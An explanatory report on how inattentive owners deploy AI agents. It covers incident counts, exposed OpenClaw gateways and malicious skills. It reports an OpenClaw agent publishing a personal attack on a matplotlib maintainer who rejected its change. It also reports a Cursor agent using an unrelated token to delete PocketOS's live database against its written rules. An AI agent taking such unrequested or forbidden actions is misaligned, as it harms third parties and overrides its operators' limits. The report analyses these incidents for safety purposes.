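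Even counts based on the same kind of material can differ widely. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, runs a monitor that automatically collects reports of AI incidents and hazards from the news. It had about 14,783 listings in May 2026, ten times as many as the AI Incident Database. When newspapers covered the Observatory's July figures, the monitor logged the more than 300 cases as a single event, titled *Record Surge in AI Loss of Control Incidents Raises Safety Concerns* (OECD, 2026).

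The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker* uses a language model to sort 1,600 incidents from the AI Incident Database by cause, type of risk and severity. The Initiative reports that the developer is unknown in almost half of them, and that around half of reported incidents now involve systems that generate images, voices or video. Richards and colleagues found that the cases with no known developer or deployer were mostly deepfakes. Many of the unknowns are therefore likely to be fraudsters who hid on purpose rather than careless owners of agents, so the high share of unknowns is weak evidence of a large anonymous long tail.

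The named developers are no better as a guide. OpenAI accounts for 14 per cent and Meta for 10 per cent of the incidents that involve the ten most frequently reported developers, but those figures are based on who built the system. If a plumber carelessly ran an agent on an OpenAI model and caused an incident, it would count towards OpenAI's total. The database has a separate field for the deployer, but its editors cannot tell from a name how many agents a deployer runs or how carefully. They could learn more from the companies' own explanations of what happened, which they have recorded since 2023, but by March 2025 only 5.8 per cent of the new incidents had one.

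### The missing denominator

Even a complete list of incidents would not show who is careless. That would require the number of incidents per deployer, or per hour that their agents run, calculated separately for large and small deployers. No public source gives these figures.

Suppose a group of deployers runs agents for *E* hours in a year, causes *r* incidents per hour, and a share *q* of those incidents gets into the record. The number of recorded incidents is then

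*C* = *E* × *r* × *q*

and the records give only *C*. Imagine that a record contains 300 incidents from small deployers and 30 from large ones. If one in 100 of the small deployers' incidents gets in, but only one in 10,000 of the large ones', the true totals are 30,000 and 300,000. The large deployers cause ten times as many incidents although they appear in the record a tenth as often. If they also run agents for a hundred times as many hours, they have only a tenth as many incidents per hour. Large deployers would then account for most incidents even though small ones were the more accident-prone.

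Aviation safety officials have a much better idea of *q*, the share of incidents that get reported. Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, cite an estimate that 91 per cent of collisions between wildlife and commercial aircraft are reported to the US aviation regulator, so 910 reports would mean about 1,000 collisions. Most reports arrive through one central system, but at least ten others contribute. No one has a comparable estimate for agents. Shaffer Shane and colleagues say they have no count of the times a model had an opportunity to scheme and behaved properly, and cannot tell how many incidents go unreported.

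The lack of a denominator also makes the 4.9-fold rise hard to interpret, because the use of agents was growing quickly. According to Anthropic, the share of projects on the code-sharing site GitHub that show signs of coding agents more than doubled after late 2025. If the use of agents doubled during the Observatory's search, and people also became 1.7 times as likely to post about misbehaviour, incidents per hour of use rose by a factor of 4.9 ÷ (2 × 1.7), or about 1.4. If the extra posts only reflected the extra use, the factor is closer to 2.5. If the most autonomous agents spread much faster than agents in general, the rate for any given kind of agent may not have risen.

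Developers could supply some of the missing data. Anthropic calculates that people who use its coding agent, Claude Code, spend an average of 20 hours a week with it, which is a first step toward counting agent-hours. Anthropic would still need to break those hours down by deployer size. Counting the hours that open-weight models run in people's homes would require a survey.

To learn more about *q* from an incident system, we need it to reach everyone who might notice harm. Wei and Heim give the example of pesticides, which can hurt both the people who spray them and consumers far away. In the United States, farm workers, poison control centres, doctors, hospitals and state governments all pass on information about pesticide harm. Wei and Heim expect knowledge about AI incidents to be similarly scattered. For Ruth's agent, an equivalent system would take reports from her mail provider and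 the forty families as well as from Ruth.

### How closely people supervise their agents

Incident records don't cover people whose agents cause no trouble. The best evidence on ordinary use comes from Anthropic's February 2026 study of autonomy, which drew on 998,481 tool calls (single actions) by customers' agents and on samples of about 500,000 sessions with Claude Code.

Claude Code asks for permission before each action unless the user changes the setting. Users with fewer than 50 sessions used full auto-approval, which lets the agent act without asking, in about 20 per cent of sessions. Among users who had reached 750 sessions, the share was over 40 per cent.

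Experienced users approve fewer of the agent's actions in advance, which may look careless, but they also interrupt it more often. Users with around ten sessions stopped the agent in 5 per cent of turns (a turn is one uninterrupted stretch of its work), compared with about 9 per cent for experienced users. Anthropic's explanation is that beginners check each action in advance and so have little reason to step in later, while experienced users let the agent work, watch it and intervene when something goes wrong. Because the default requires approval, some of the shift away from it may just be people discovering that they can turn it off.

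Approval prompts do not guarantee that users pay attention, since people get used to clicking "yes". Users accept 93 per cent of the permission requests they see, according to the newsletter Resilient Cyber, though most of those requests may well deserve approval.

The rise in interruptions is not firm evidence of care either. Anthropic had Claude sort a sample of them by reason. In 32 per cent, users were supplying missing technical context or correcting a mistake, and in 17 per cent they stepped in because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Someone who stops an agent because it is slow is not necessarily watching out for other people. Experienced users probably also take on harder jobs, which need more steering.

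The difference between the two groups may reflect who keeps using the agent more than how users change with experience. The comparison covers only people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who reached 750 sessions by the time the study appeared had averaged about five a day. These are presumably professional software developers, and they may have preferred auto-approval from the start. People who tried the agent for a weekend and gave up are not in the experienced group.

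The study reports some reassuring averages for customers' agents. About 80 per cent of tool calls came from agents with at least one apparent safeguard, such as restricted permissions or a requirement for human approval. A human seemed to be involved in some way in 73 per cent of calls, and only 0.8 per cent appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer.

Claude made each of these judgements from the context of a single call. When Anthropic's staff checked, they found that Claude sometimes saw human involvement where there was none, so the figures for oversight are probably too high. The figures also leave out some oversight, because Anthropic cannot see customers' later reviews.

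Even 0.8 per cent of the sample is about 8,000 irreversible actions. The most worrying are those taken by agents without any safeguard, but the averages do not show how many there were. If irreversible actions were as likely as any others to lack safeguards, there would be about 1,600. There could be far fewer if people add safeguards where mistakes would do more harm. But humans were involved less often in harder work, in 67 per cent of calls for highly complex tasks compared with 87 per cent for the simplest, such as editing a line of code.

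Averages can also stay the same while the extremes change. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the typical turn in Claude Code stayed at about 45 seconds, while the longest one in a thousand grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes, before falling back somewhat. If a few badly supervised agents cause most of the harm, the length of the typical turn is a poor guide to the risk.

Small deployers are especially hard to see in this kind of data. Anthropic sampled tool calls, so one company whose agents make a million calls counts as much as a thousand hobbyists whose agents make a thousand each. It also left out groups of similar actions that too few customers performed. This sensibly protects privacy, but it removes the one-off arrangements in which a careless owner might be doing something nobody else would try. The published results also do not separate hobbyists from large firms.

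The study does not cover people who use other developers' models, including everyone who runs an open-weight model at home, and they may be more or less careful than Anthropic's customers. Anthropic could not always tell real work from tests, and it believes that many of the riskiest actions in the sample were security exercises. The data also end in early 2026. The number of Claude Code users doubled between January and mid-February of that year, so newcomers may soon have outnumbered the people the study describes.

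### From reading to acting

How much care an agent needs depends on what it can do, and that has changed quickly. In *How are AI agents used?* (2026), Stein, a researcher at the UK's AI Security Institute and Oxford University, examined 177,436 agent tools published between November 2024 and February 2026. All of them use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to other software. Stein used software to sort them into perception tools, which fetch and read data; reasoning tools, which analyse it; and action tools, which change something, such as by editing a file, sending an email or steering a drone.

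Action tools rose from 27 per cent of use to 65 per cent over those sixteen months. Most of the growth came from general-purpose tools that let an agent operate a web browser or a whole computer. A tool made for sending one cryptocurrency can lose only that currency, but an agent that controls Ruth's browser can do almost anything she could do on any site where she is logged in. General-purpose tools therefore raise the possible harm per incident in the earlier calculation, even if the chance of an incident stays the same.

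Most action tools support medium-stakes work. Stein rated the stakes by how much the decisions of people in the matching occupations usually affect others, and found that among the riskier tools, those for financial transactions were growing fast.

Software work accounts for 67 per cent of the tools and 90 per cent of the downloads. Anthropic likewise found that software engineering made up nearly half of its customers' tool calls. This is probably one reason the accidents recorded so far have been fairly mild. Programmers often keep backups and earlier versions of their work, and Shaffer Shane and colleagues note that such measures made many of the losses they found recoverable. Backups can't undo the leak of a medical note, so programmers' accidents may be a poor guide to what happens as other people take up agents.

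Stein measures use by downloads, and has download figures for only 42,498 of the tools, about a quarter. A download does not show whether an agent ever called the tool or who downloaded it. A firm's automated systems may fetch the same tool thousands of times, while a hobbyist may fetch it once and use it every day. Stein therefore has good evidence that agents in general can do more, but very little on whether small deployers' agents can.

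The tools that agents use seem to be getting easier for amateurs to make. AI helped write 62 per cent of new MCP servers, the small programs that supply these tools, in February 2026, up from 6 per cent in January 2025. Someone who can't program a connection between an agent and a bank account can now ask another agent to write it.

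## OpenClaw: thousands of personal agents left open to the internet

OpenClaw is free software that connects a language model to its owner's computer and online accounts. The owner gives it orders through WhatsApp, Telegram or another chat app. It brought agents with such wide access to people who had never programmed. The Austrian developer Peter Steinberger released it in November 2025 as a weekend project called Clawdbot. After Anthropic raised trademark concerns, he renamed it Moltbot on 27 January 2026 and OpenClaw two days later.

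According to Li, Shu and colleagues (2026) in *ASTELD*, OpenClaw had gained 60,000 GitHub stars (bookmarks) within four days of its second renaming, and had more than three million monthly users by late April. They attribute its appeal to simple installation and a chat window that people already knew how to use. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) also credits convenience and a low set-up cost. In March the enthusiasm spread to China, where traffic rose about fifteenfold in a month and the press wrote of a "lobster craze", a pun on "claw".

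The central program, the gateway, runs all day on the owner's computer or on a rented server. When a chat message arrives, the gateway passes it to the model, the model chooses an action, and a tool carries it out with all the powers of the owner's user account. The model then receives the result and chooses the next step, with no limit on the number of steps by default. The owner can also manage the agent from a control page in a web browser. OpenClaw keeps its passwords and access keys in unencrypted text files, so anyone who takes over the gateway can get them, along with an agent already set up to use them.

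Owners add abilities to their agents by downloading skills. *VeriGrey* (2026) describes a skill as a script and a plain-language description, which the model reads to decide when to use the script. Anyone with a GitHub account could upload a skill to ClawHub, the project's marketplace. The second most downloaded skill there lets an agent find and install more skills by itself.

### Counting the exposed instances

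An exposed instance is a running agent whose control interface anyone on the public internet can reach. Security companies find these agents by scanning large numbers of internet addresses and examining the responses. In *OpenClaw in the Wild*, Censys searched for control pages that carried either of the project's first two names and found 21,639 on 31 January 2026, up from about 1,000 less than a week earlier. Cruz reported in *OpenClaw🦞 (ex-Moltbot (ex-Clawdbot))* that the security company Bitsight had seen more than 30,000 between 27 January and 8 February.

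On 9 February the security company SecurityScorecard published the results of a wider search. It identified OpenClaw by its browser-tab icon and by names in security certificates, according to *SecurityScorecard STRIKE Report Analysis (Feb 2026)*, which checks the company's claims against OpenClaw's code. Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Find 40,000+ Exposed OpenClaw Instances* reports that the search found 40,214 instances at 28,663 addresses. Techzine's *Over 40,000 OpenClaw agents vulnerable* adds that attackers could take complete control of the host computer in 12,812 cases.

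Later totals vary far more. *What Censys's OpenClaw Count Reveals That February's Headlines Did Not* (CyberDesserts, 2026) gives one total from SecurityScorecard and another from CyberDesserts's own search of Censys's data. *250k+ OpenClaw Instances Exposed Online* (AI Insight Log) describes a public list of exposed agents.

| Date in 2026 | Total | What it covers | Where reported |
|---|---|---|---|
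| 31 January | 21,639 | Control pages with either of the first two names | Censys |
| 27 January to 8 February | Over 30,000 | Instances seen during the period | Cruz |
| 9 February | 40,214 | Instances, at 28,663 addresses | Infosecurity Magazine |
| February peak | 135,000 | Instances in SecurityScorecard's continuous scans | CyberDesserts |
| 31 March | 63,070 | Instances that had just answered on one of four ports | CyberDesserts |
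| Late March | Over 500,000 | Internet-facing instances in "live checks" | Li and colleagues |
| Undated | 250,586 | Entries on a public list | AI Insight Log |

The totals of 63,070 and 500,000 both describe late March, so growth cannot explain the gap. Differences in method can, since CyberDesserts warns that two ways of recognising the software can give results that differ a thousandfold on the same day. The public list notes whether each agent is active, so its total may include some that have gone offline. CyberDesserts publishes its exact search, so 63,070 is the easiest figure to check. It is probably too low, because the search covered only four ports (the numbered channels on which a program accepts connections) and would miss an agent behind an ordinary web server. There is good evidence for at least 60,000 exposed agents, but much weaker evidence for half a million.

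Strangers could find many of these agents but not get into them, because most of the pages Censys found still required a token, a long secret code that works like a password. BeyondMachines' *Clawdbot Security Issues* warned early on of over 1,000 servers with no login. Estimates of how many agents an attacker could take over vary less than the totals do, from 12,812 in February to over 15,000 in late March, according to Li and colleagues. Infosecurity Magazine reported that 63 per cent of deployments were vulnerable, a figure that presumably includes lesser flaws, since 12,812 is only 32 per cent of the instances.

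### Who opened the gateway

On an ordinary computer, OpenClaw's control interface accepts connections only from programs on the same machine by default, a setting called "loopback", according to *Network exposure*, a page of the project's documentation. Censys described the same default in January, and the check of OpenClaw's code found it in a version from early February. SiliconANGLE (2026), reporting on SecurityScorecard's findings, blamed the default setting and wrote that the interface is accessible from the internet unless the owner restricts it, which is wrong for an ordinary computer.

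The claim is closer to the truth for Docker, a popular tool that runs software in an isolated environment called a container. A gateway that accepts only local connections is of little use there, since nothing outside the container can connect to it. In February, the project's ready-made Docker settings opened the gateway to other machines. According to the current documentation, the gateway also listens on all networks when it runs in a container, but whether strangers can reach it depends on how the owner or hosting company has connected the container to the outside. Another version of OpenClaw's documentation listed local-only connections as the default even for Docker, and explained how to allow others.

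Even a gateway open to the internet should have required a login. According to OpenClaw's *Configuration — gateway*, the software will not start a gateway that accepts outside connections unless it has a login, and the set-up wizard creates a token automatically. But the maintainers tightened this check only on 26 January, a day before the project dropped the name Clawdbot. In SecurityScorecard's February search, 39.5 per cent of the exposed instances still carried that name, and many of those probably lacked the stricter check.

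A separate flaw let visitors skip the login on some gateways whose owners had put a web server such as Nginx in front to handle incoming connections. According to the security company Tenable, the gateway trusted anything that came from its own machine, so it treated every visitor Nginx passed on as the owner. The current version rejects such connections until the owner has configured this setup properly.

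So many people probably changed a safe setting because they run their agents on rented servers. Alibaba Cloud hosted 45 per cent of the instances SecurityScorecard found, and DigitalOcean hosted another 24.5 per cent. People who rent a server connect to it remotely, so they can use a local-only control page only through an encrypted tunnel. The documentation recommends this, but opening the gateway is quicker. Some hosting companies require an open gateway. E2B's guide, for example, tells customers to open it to all networks because the company's service cannot connect otherwise, and lists a token as an option.

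Agents on ordinary machines were exposed because their owners changed the default setting or followed a guide that told them to. In containers, the project's own default was partly responsible. Old versions and the Nginx flaw could then let a stranger in without a password.

### What owners choose and what they report

*Value-Sensitive Delegation in Everyday AI Agent Use* (Ma, Yang and colleagues, 2026) found that people decide what their agent may access mostly when they install it. The study used a language model to sort 73,093 Reddit posts, written between the end of January and late April, in which people described their own use of OpenClaw. For each post, the model identified what mattered most to the writer and whether the writer got it. In about a tenth of the posts, the main concern was which files, accounts and networks the agent could access.

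Risk was the outcome these posts mentioned most often (719 of 2,425 posts). The writers were usually describing access they had granted rather than damage they had suffered. Most of those who worried about risk felt their concern had not been addressed, while people who had set limits beforehand often described useful results. Other owners kept giving their agents more access, including one who was arranging a phone number and a debit card for the agent.

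People choose what the agent can access when they have the least experience with it, and that choice then applies to every later task. Owners can also protect themselves without protecting others. One owner sensibly put OpenClaw on a rented server to keep it away from personal files, but the exposed gateways were concentrated on rented servers. If Ruth did the same and then connected her mailbox, the forty families would be no safer.

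Ma and colleagues counted posts rather than people, and Reddit users may not be typical owners. The coders who checked a sample of 400 posts could see the model's answers, which probably raised the agreement between them.

*Then there's prompt injection, a malicious email,* (Akhond, Khatun and Uddin, 2026) focused on security complaints. The three researchers, at York University in Toronto, collected more than 25,000 Reddit posts from January to July 2026. Two language models both flagged 1,218 of them as possible security reports, and the researchers kept 162 after reading them. They added 180 of the 358 security issues on OpenClaw's GitHub page, then matched all of these reports to a standard catalogue of software weaknesses.

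This produced 521 weaknesses of 59 types. The largest group was access control (184, or 35.3 per cent), followed by exposure of sensitive data (96) and injection, where untrusted text or code influences the agent (87). Access control includes both gateways that let strangers in and agents that exceed their permissions, so the 35.3 per cent is not the share of owners who left a gateway open. One user, for example, connected OpenClaw to two chat services and reported that it began sending messages without permission, including on Instagram.

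Akhond and colleagues did not test whether attackers could exploit the weaknesses, and their percentages describe what people report rather than how often things go wrong. They also extracted 543 pieces of security advice from the comments; 27 per cent concerned limiting access and 17 per cent concerned isolating the agent. They take the repetition of this advice as a sign that users are making up for missing safeguards, and argue that OpenClaw should build these protections in. The advice shows that some owners know how to secure their agents, but it comes from people who were already discussing security.

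### Break-ins, thefts and malicious skills

The best-documented attacks came through ClawHub, the skills marketplace. In February the security company Koi checked 2,857 skills there and found that 341, about 12 per cent, were malicious. Later reports raised the total to 1,184, according to Li and colleagues. But the marketplace had grown to over 40,000 skills by April, so the malicious share may not have risen.

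In the main campaign, a skill displayed a fake error message and told the user to paste in a command to fix it. The command installed Atomic Stealer, a program that collects browser passwords and cryptocurrency wallets. Another skill posed as a weather assistant and stole access keys. The thieves acted deliberately, but they relied on carelessness by both ClawHub and the agents' owners. ClawHub required only that a publisher's GitHub account be at least a week old, and owners ran strangers' code on machines that held their passwords. A Reddit user cited in the York study wrote that "real devs" installed a skill that took their cloud passwords and server keys. The number of malicious skills is a poor guide to the number of victims, because a skill did harm only if someone installed it.

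Evidence of break-ins through exposed gateways is weaker. SecurityScorecard linked 549 of the exposed instances with earlier breaches. Infosecurity Magazine presents this as a sign that attacks had begun, but the link does not show that anyone got in through OpenClaw. The AI-written summary in the OECD incident entry *Tens of Thousands of OpenClaw AI Systems Exposed to Security Breaches* (2026) refers to confirmed data breaches in several countries, while the explanation below it refers to researchers' demonstrations.

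On 31 March, 9,993 internet addresses were probing OpenClaw's usual port, and the monitoring company GreyNoise classed 3,282 of them as malicious, CyberDesserts reports. Some of the probes may have been aimed at other software that uses the same port, and the figures don't show whether any led to a break-in.

Much of the reported damage fell on owners. One owner woke to find that an agent stuck in a loop had used about two million tokens (the units of text that model companies charge for) in six hours. The press reported that another agent had deleted a Meta director's entire inbox. Harm to third parties is harder to trace, because people whose messages were in a stolen mailbox may never learn where the leak began. In the clearest case of harm to an outsider, an OpenClaw agent called MJ Rathbun publicly attacked a volunteer, which required neither an exposed gateway nor a malicious skill.

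### After the warnings

The project was poorly prepared for its popularity. When Steinberger opened it to outside contributors in January, it had no security response team and did not require reviews of skills, according to Li and colleagues. He joined OpenAI in February, and the project announced that a foundation would take over. *A Security Analysis of the OpenClaw AI Agent Framework* (2026) reports that researchers had filed 470 security advisories by mid-April. Of these, 150 arrived in the second half of February, while the maintainers were still adding fixes for the first 73. The total is high partly because so many people were looking for flaws.

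OpenClaw's maintainers changed several defaults. A January release, *clawdbot 2026.1.8*, restricted who could send an agent direct messages. A test version at the end of March blocked many installations of skills and other add-ons when a safety scan failed or found dangerous code, unless the owner used an override with "dangerously" in its name. Scanning has limits because, as *VeriGrey* points out, scanners assess each skill separately and not the agent that uses it. In May, however, OpenClaw favoured convenience by extending its container defaults to servers rented from the company Fly, so gateways there now listen on all networks unless the owner changes the setting.

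Employers could warn their own staff. The University of Toronto's *OpenClaw vulnerability notification* explained one serious flaw and its fix, and advised turning off automatic downloads from the service that distributes OpenClaw so that someone could review each package first. Turning them off protects against a malicious update but delays fixes if nobody reviews the packages. For companies, the chipmaker Nvidia announced NemoClaw, a security layer that confines the agent and restricts its network connections. Neither measure does much for a hobbyist with no IT department.

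China's government went further, and on 11 March restricted state-run companies and government agencies from installing OpenClaw on office devices and on personal phones connected to company networks. It also told bank employees to declare existing installations. Meanwhile, local governments in Shenzhen and Wuxi were subsidising companies that built on OpenClaw. The restrictions did not cover private users, and at the end of March about half of the 63,070 exposed agents were on servers belonging to Tencent, Alibaba and Baidu.

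CyberDesserts concludes that exposure fell by roughly 53 per cent between February and the end of March, but it compares SecurityScorecard's count of 135,000 with 63,070 from a search of Censys's data. Censys's count in January was 21,639, so its figures almost tripled. Part of that rise comes from a change in the search terms, because the January search missed pages that already carried the name OpenClaw. If those pages made up 22 per cent of the total, as they did in SecurityScorecard's February results, the January count should have been about 28,000, and the number still more than doubled. Exposure may have peaked in February and then fallen, but no single method confirms this.

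### Can one default outweigh thousands of careful users?

Suppose a million people install an agent, and nine in ten never touch its network setting. An open default exposes 900,000 of them. A local-only default exposes at most 100,000, even if everyone who touches the setting opens it. An open default would do as well only if eight in nine of the people who would have left the setting alone closed it themselves.

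OpenClaw's figures are consistent with this reasoning. If each of its three million monthly users ran one agent, 63,070 exposed agents would be 2 per cent of the total, and even 500,000 exposed agents would be 17 per cent. The local-only default is not the only reason for the low share, because home routers normally block incoming connections anyway.

A default is much less effective when it stops people from doing what they want. Owners of rented servers opened the gateway because they needed to reach it. OpenClaw can also ask for approval before it runs a command, but Microsoft found that most users told it to stop asking, according to Li and colleagues. Owners seem to have kept the login requirement more often. Most of the exposed pages that Censys found still had it, probably because entering a token once takes almost no effort.

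Faults in the shared software are stronger evidence for the claim, because they affected even owners who had done everything right. Until the release of 29 January, a malicious website could steal the gateway's token and take over the agent, even if the gateway accepted only local connections. OSV's *CVE-2026-28472* (2026) records another flaw, in versions before 2026.2.2, that let an attacker skip an identity check by supplying a token, because the gateway did not check that the token was valid. The maintainers could fix such faults for everyone in one release, but each owner still had to install it, and in SecurityScorecard's February search 78 per cent of the exposed agents were still running under one of the project's two earlier names.

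## One inattentive owner: the MJ Rathbun and PocketOS cases

A fault in shared software can reach thousands of owners at once, but one owner's inattention can be enough to cause harm. In February 2026, an OpenClaw agent called MJ Rathbun offered a small speed improvement to matplotlib, a free Python library for drawing charts. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer who helps maintain the library, refused it, and the agent published an attack on him.

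### The refusal and the attack

Matplotlib requires a human in the loop for new code, to spare the volunteers who check contributions. The volunteers had been dealing with a surge of poor submissions from people using coding agents, according to Shambaugh's comments in Gizmodo. The project had also set this task aside for beginners. Shambaugh explains in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* that he had found the improvement himself and spent longer writing it up than making the change would have taken, so that a newcomer could learn from it. That effort is wasted on an agent. The maintainers later decided the improvement was too fragile to be worth having, so they would have turned it down from anyone.

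The agent ran continuously for 59 hours, from the evening of Tuesday 10 February until Friday morning. Eight hours in, it published a 1,100-word post on its own blog accusing Shambaugh of gatekeeping. It then linked to the post in the discussion of the refused change and told him his prejudice was hurting matplotlib, as Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI, recorded that week. The agent published an apology before the 59 hours were over, but the attack stayed online.

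About a quarter of the comments Shambaugh saw online took the agent's side, mostly where people had followed a link to its blog and had not read his account. This is his own impression of comments about himself, but it suggests the post did some damage. He was also unusually well prepared. He knew he was dealing with an agent rather than an obsessive person who might come to his house, had already removed his personal details from data brokers' lists, and had several free hours that day to write a reply.

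### What the owner had set up

The agent's owner came forward anonymously six days after the attack. They described the agent as a social experiment to see whether it could contribute to scientific software. They had told it to find bugs in open-source projects, fix them, submit the fixes and set its own reminders to check for responses. The owner's messages were mostly five to ten words long. When the agent reported a comment on its work, they usually replied with something like "you respond, dont ask me".

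OpenClaw keeps an agent's personality in a text file called SOUL.md, which the agent reads at the start of each session. MJ Rathbun's file was in plain English and fitted on a page. It included the line "Your a scientific programming God!" and instructions for the agent to have strong opinions, push back against humans who tried to intimidate it, and support free speech. The rule labeled the only real one prohibited being an "asshole" and leaking private information, and allowed everything else.

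Shambaugh was struck by how ordinary the file was. Getting a model to misbehave usually takes a jailbreak, an elaborate prompt that gets around its safety training, but this file didn't contain one. A developer scanning requests for known jailbreaks would have found nothing to block.

The owner may not have written the whole file. OpenClaw's standard version includes an invitation for the agent to revise the text as it learns who it is, and the owner did not know when the lines about free speech and not standing down had appeared. Some sentences have spelling mistakes that look human, while others read like a model's work. The file also includes an instruction to tell the owner about any change, but that is little protection if the owner barely reads the agent's messages.

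The owner's most harmful careless choice was probably using a public blog for progress reports. They had told the agent to blog often so they could follow its work there instead of receiving messages. The public could therefore read each post at least as soon as the owner did. Reviewing each post as a draft before it was published would have taken the owner a few minutes a day.

The agent had been bringing comments to its owner, and the owner removed this check too by telling it not to ask about them. The owner also sent it to work among volunteers who had not agreed to take part in an experiment. At least one of the projects had rules requiring human involvement, which the owner was not providing. Once people complained, the owner told the agent to act more professionally. The owner left it running for six days after the attack and has not explained why.

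The owner did take some precautions. The agent had its own accounts and ran on a separate virtual machine, a simulated computer that kept it away from the owner's files. This was good practice, and better than that of many OpenClaw owners, but it protected only the owner's data and did not limit what the agent could publish about other people.

The owner also switched between models from several companies, so no one company saw everything the agent was doing. If one company's model read about Shambaugh and another's wrote the post, neither company's records would show both steps. The owner may have wanted to avoid scrutiny, or may just have been trying out models or saving money.

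### Did the agent act alone?

Shambaugh estimates a 75 per cent chance that the agent wrote and published the attack without its owner's direction or approval, a 20 per cent chance that the owner directed or approved it, and a 5 per cent chance that a human wrote it or generated it in an ordinary chat session.

As evidence for the first explanation, he cites the agent's regular activity day and night, and long posts that appeared too quickly for a person to have researched and written them. The posts had the mannerisms and factual errors of AI writing, whereas the owner's later statement rambled, contained spelling mistakes and used a different kind of apostrophe. The agent also apologised and attacked nobody else, which would be odd if someone were using it to cause trouble, and the personality file is enough to explain its tone.

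The main reason to suspect that the owner directed the agent is that so little can be verified. The owner is anonymous, offered a half-hearted apology, and could have invented both the statement and the file. They could also message the agent throughout the 59 hours. Profit is another possible motive, because someone launched a cryptocurrency named after the agent an hour or two after the story spread, though Shambaugh suspects it was unconnected opportunists.

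He gives the remaining 5 per cent to a human impostor because no agent was known to have done such a thing before and people do pose as agents. An early study from Tsinghua University estimated that humans were behind 54 per cent of the activity on Moltbook, a social network meant for AI agents.

The activity records are good evidence against an impostor, but they barely distinguish the first two explanations. An agent that works for 59 hours could receive a single malicious instruction in that time. Willison likewise thought the attack looked like something an OpenClaw agent might do unprompted, but that an owner could easily have asked for it. Much of the remaining evidence for autonomy comes from the owner, who would rather seem inattentive than malicious. The agent's logs might have settled the matter, but the owner deleted the agent's virtual machine and server, according to Slashdot's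 *Hit Piece-Writing AI Deleted. But Is This a Warning About AI-Generated Harassment?* (2026).

Shambaugh thinks it matters less than people suppose whether the owner intended the attack, because both possibilities are bad for the next target. The owner's intent matters more for prevention. A rule that owners must approve posts would stop an attack that nobody intended, but an owner who wanted the attack would approve it.

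### An owner nobody could find

Shambaugh had no one to complain to. He could write to the agent, and he publicly asked its owner to get in touch, offering to let them stay anonymous if they could prove they controlled its accounts. He could do little else until they replied. He later found clues to the owner's location and background but kept them to himself because he did not want to start a witch hunt.

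In a second mishap that week, the technology news site Ars Technica covered the story and attributed to Shambaugh several sentences that AI used by a reporter had made up. Nobody had checked the AI's text in either case, but this time readers knew who was responsible. More than a thousand of them commented, and within days the site had withdrawn the article and the reporter had apologised. Shambaugh treats this as an example of accountability working as it should.

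An untraceable owner also has less reason to be careful. If nobody can identify the owner, the share of other people's losses that the owner bears (*k* in the earlier formula) is close to zero. The separate machine and accounts had already limited what this owner could lose directly. Almost no precaution would therefore have been worth taking for the owner, however much it would have reduced Shambaugh's losses.

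A company that sold the owner access to a model or rented them a server could probably have identified them, because such companies usually have their customers' payment details. But Shambaugh did not know which companies were involved, and they would have had no obvious reason to tell him who the owner was. If the agent had used an open-weight model on a home computer, there might have been no such records. Shambaugh wants rules that let people trace an agent to its owner.

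### PocketOS: nine seconds on a Friday

PocketOS is a small company that makes software car rental businesses use to manage bookings, payments and vehicles. An AI agent deleted the company's data, and about thirty hours later its founder, Jer Crane, published a detailed and furious account of what happened.

On Friday 24 April 2026, according to Crane's *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, the programming tool Cursor was using Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 for a routine task in the staging environment, a copy of the system for testing. When some login details did not match, the agent decided to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosted PocketOS's data. It needed an access token and found one in a file unrelated to its task. Crane had created that token to add and remove web addresses. The agent used it to send Railway a single command, and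 nine seconds later the live database was gone, apparently along with its backups.

The next morning, drivers arrived to collect cars from businesses that no longer had a record of them. The newest backup Crane could restore was three months old. Crane spent the day helping customers rebuild their bookings from payment records, calendars and confirmation emails.

Railway's account agrees on the main events. In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab writes for the company that anyone who deleted a volume through its website had 48 hours to undo it, but the same command sent directly by a program took effect at once. Railway had designed that route for scripts, whose commands were presumably deliberate. Within days, it added the 48-hour delay there too.

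Crane complains that every Railway token has unlimited powers, while Abdelwahab lists narrower kinds, including tokens confined to one project or one environment. Both may be partly right. Abdelwahab concedes that the set-up process did not make the choice clear and that its easiest path gave a token more access than the job required. The narrower tokens he describes also restrict which project or environment a command can affect more than what the command can do, so a token for managing the live site's web addresses might still have been able to delete the site's data.

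They also disagree about the backups. Crane quotes Railway's documentation as stating that wiping a volume deletes its backups. Abdelwahab says that the command made them look unavailable, and that Railway keeps copies elsewhere in case of disaster. Railway recovered the data by 27 April, apparently in full, according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026). The lasting harm was therefore a chaotic weekend for PocketOS and its customers. For those thirty hours, though, Railway could not tell Crane whether recovery was possible.

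Crane blames Cursor and Railway, and has a fair case. PocketOS was paying for a leading model, had confined its work to the test environment, and had written safety rules for it. Crane did not know the token could delete anything. But PocketOS left the token where the agent could read it and kept no recent backup outside Railway, although other businesses depended on the data. Crane also does not say whether the agent needed approval before running commands.

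The written rules prohibited guessing and running destructive commands that the user had not requested, but they did not prevent the deletion. When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent listed the rules it had broken and wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the test environment. Crane calls this a confession, but it is weak evidence of why the agent acted, because a model can produce a plausible explanation of almost anything on request. It does suggest that the model had access to the rules. Crane also cites a December 2025 case in which a Cursor user typed "DO NOT RUN ANYTHING" and the agent ran more commands. Crane concludes that instructions to a model are only advice, and that real limits have to be built into tokens and the services that accept them.

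Railway now steers customers towards a connection built for agents, with short-lived access and a fixed set of tools. An agent can still do harm with a tool it is allowed to use, so Abdelwahab's claim that this connection makes it impossible for an agent to go rogue is too strong. The 48-hour delay is the stronger protection because it works even when the agent, the owner and the token all fail.

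PocketOS resembles the earlier example of a two-person firm with the passwords to forty hospitals. It had few staff, but a mistake there affected every business that relied on its software, and then the people queuing for cars.

### A place in the queue and a lost inbox

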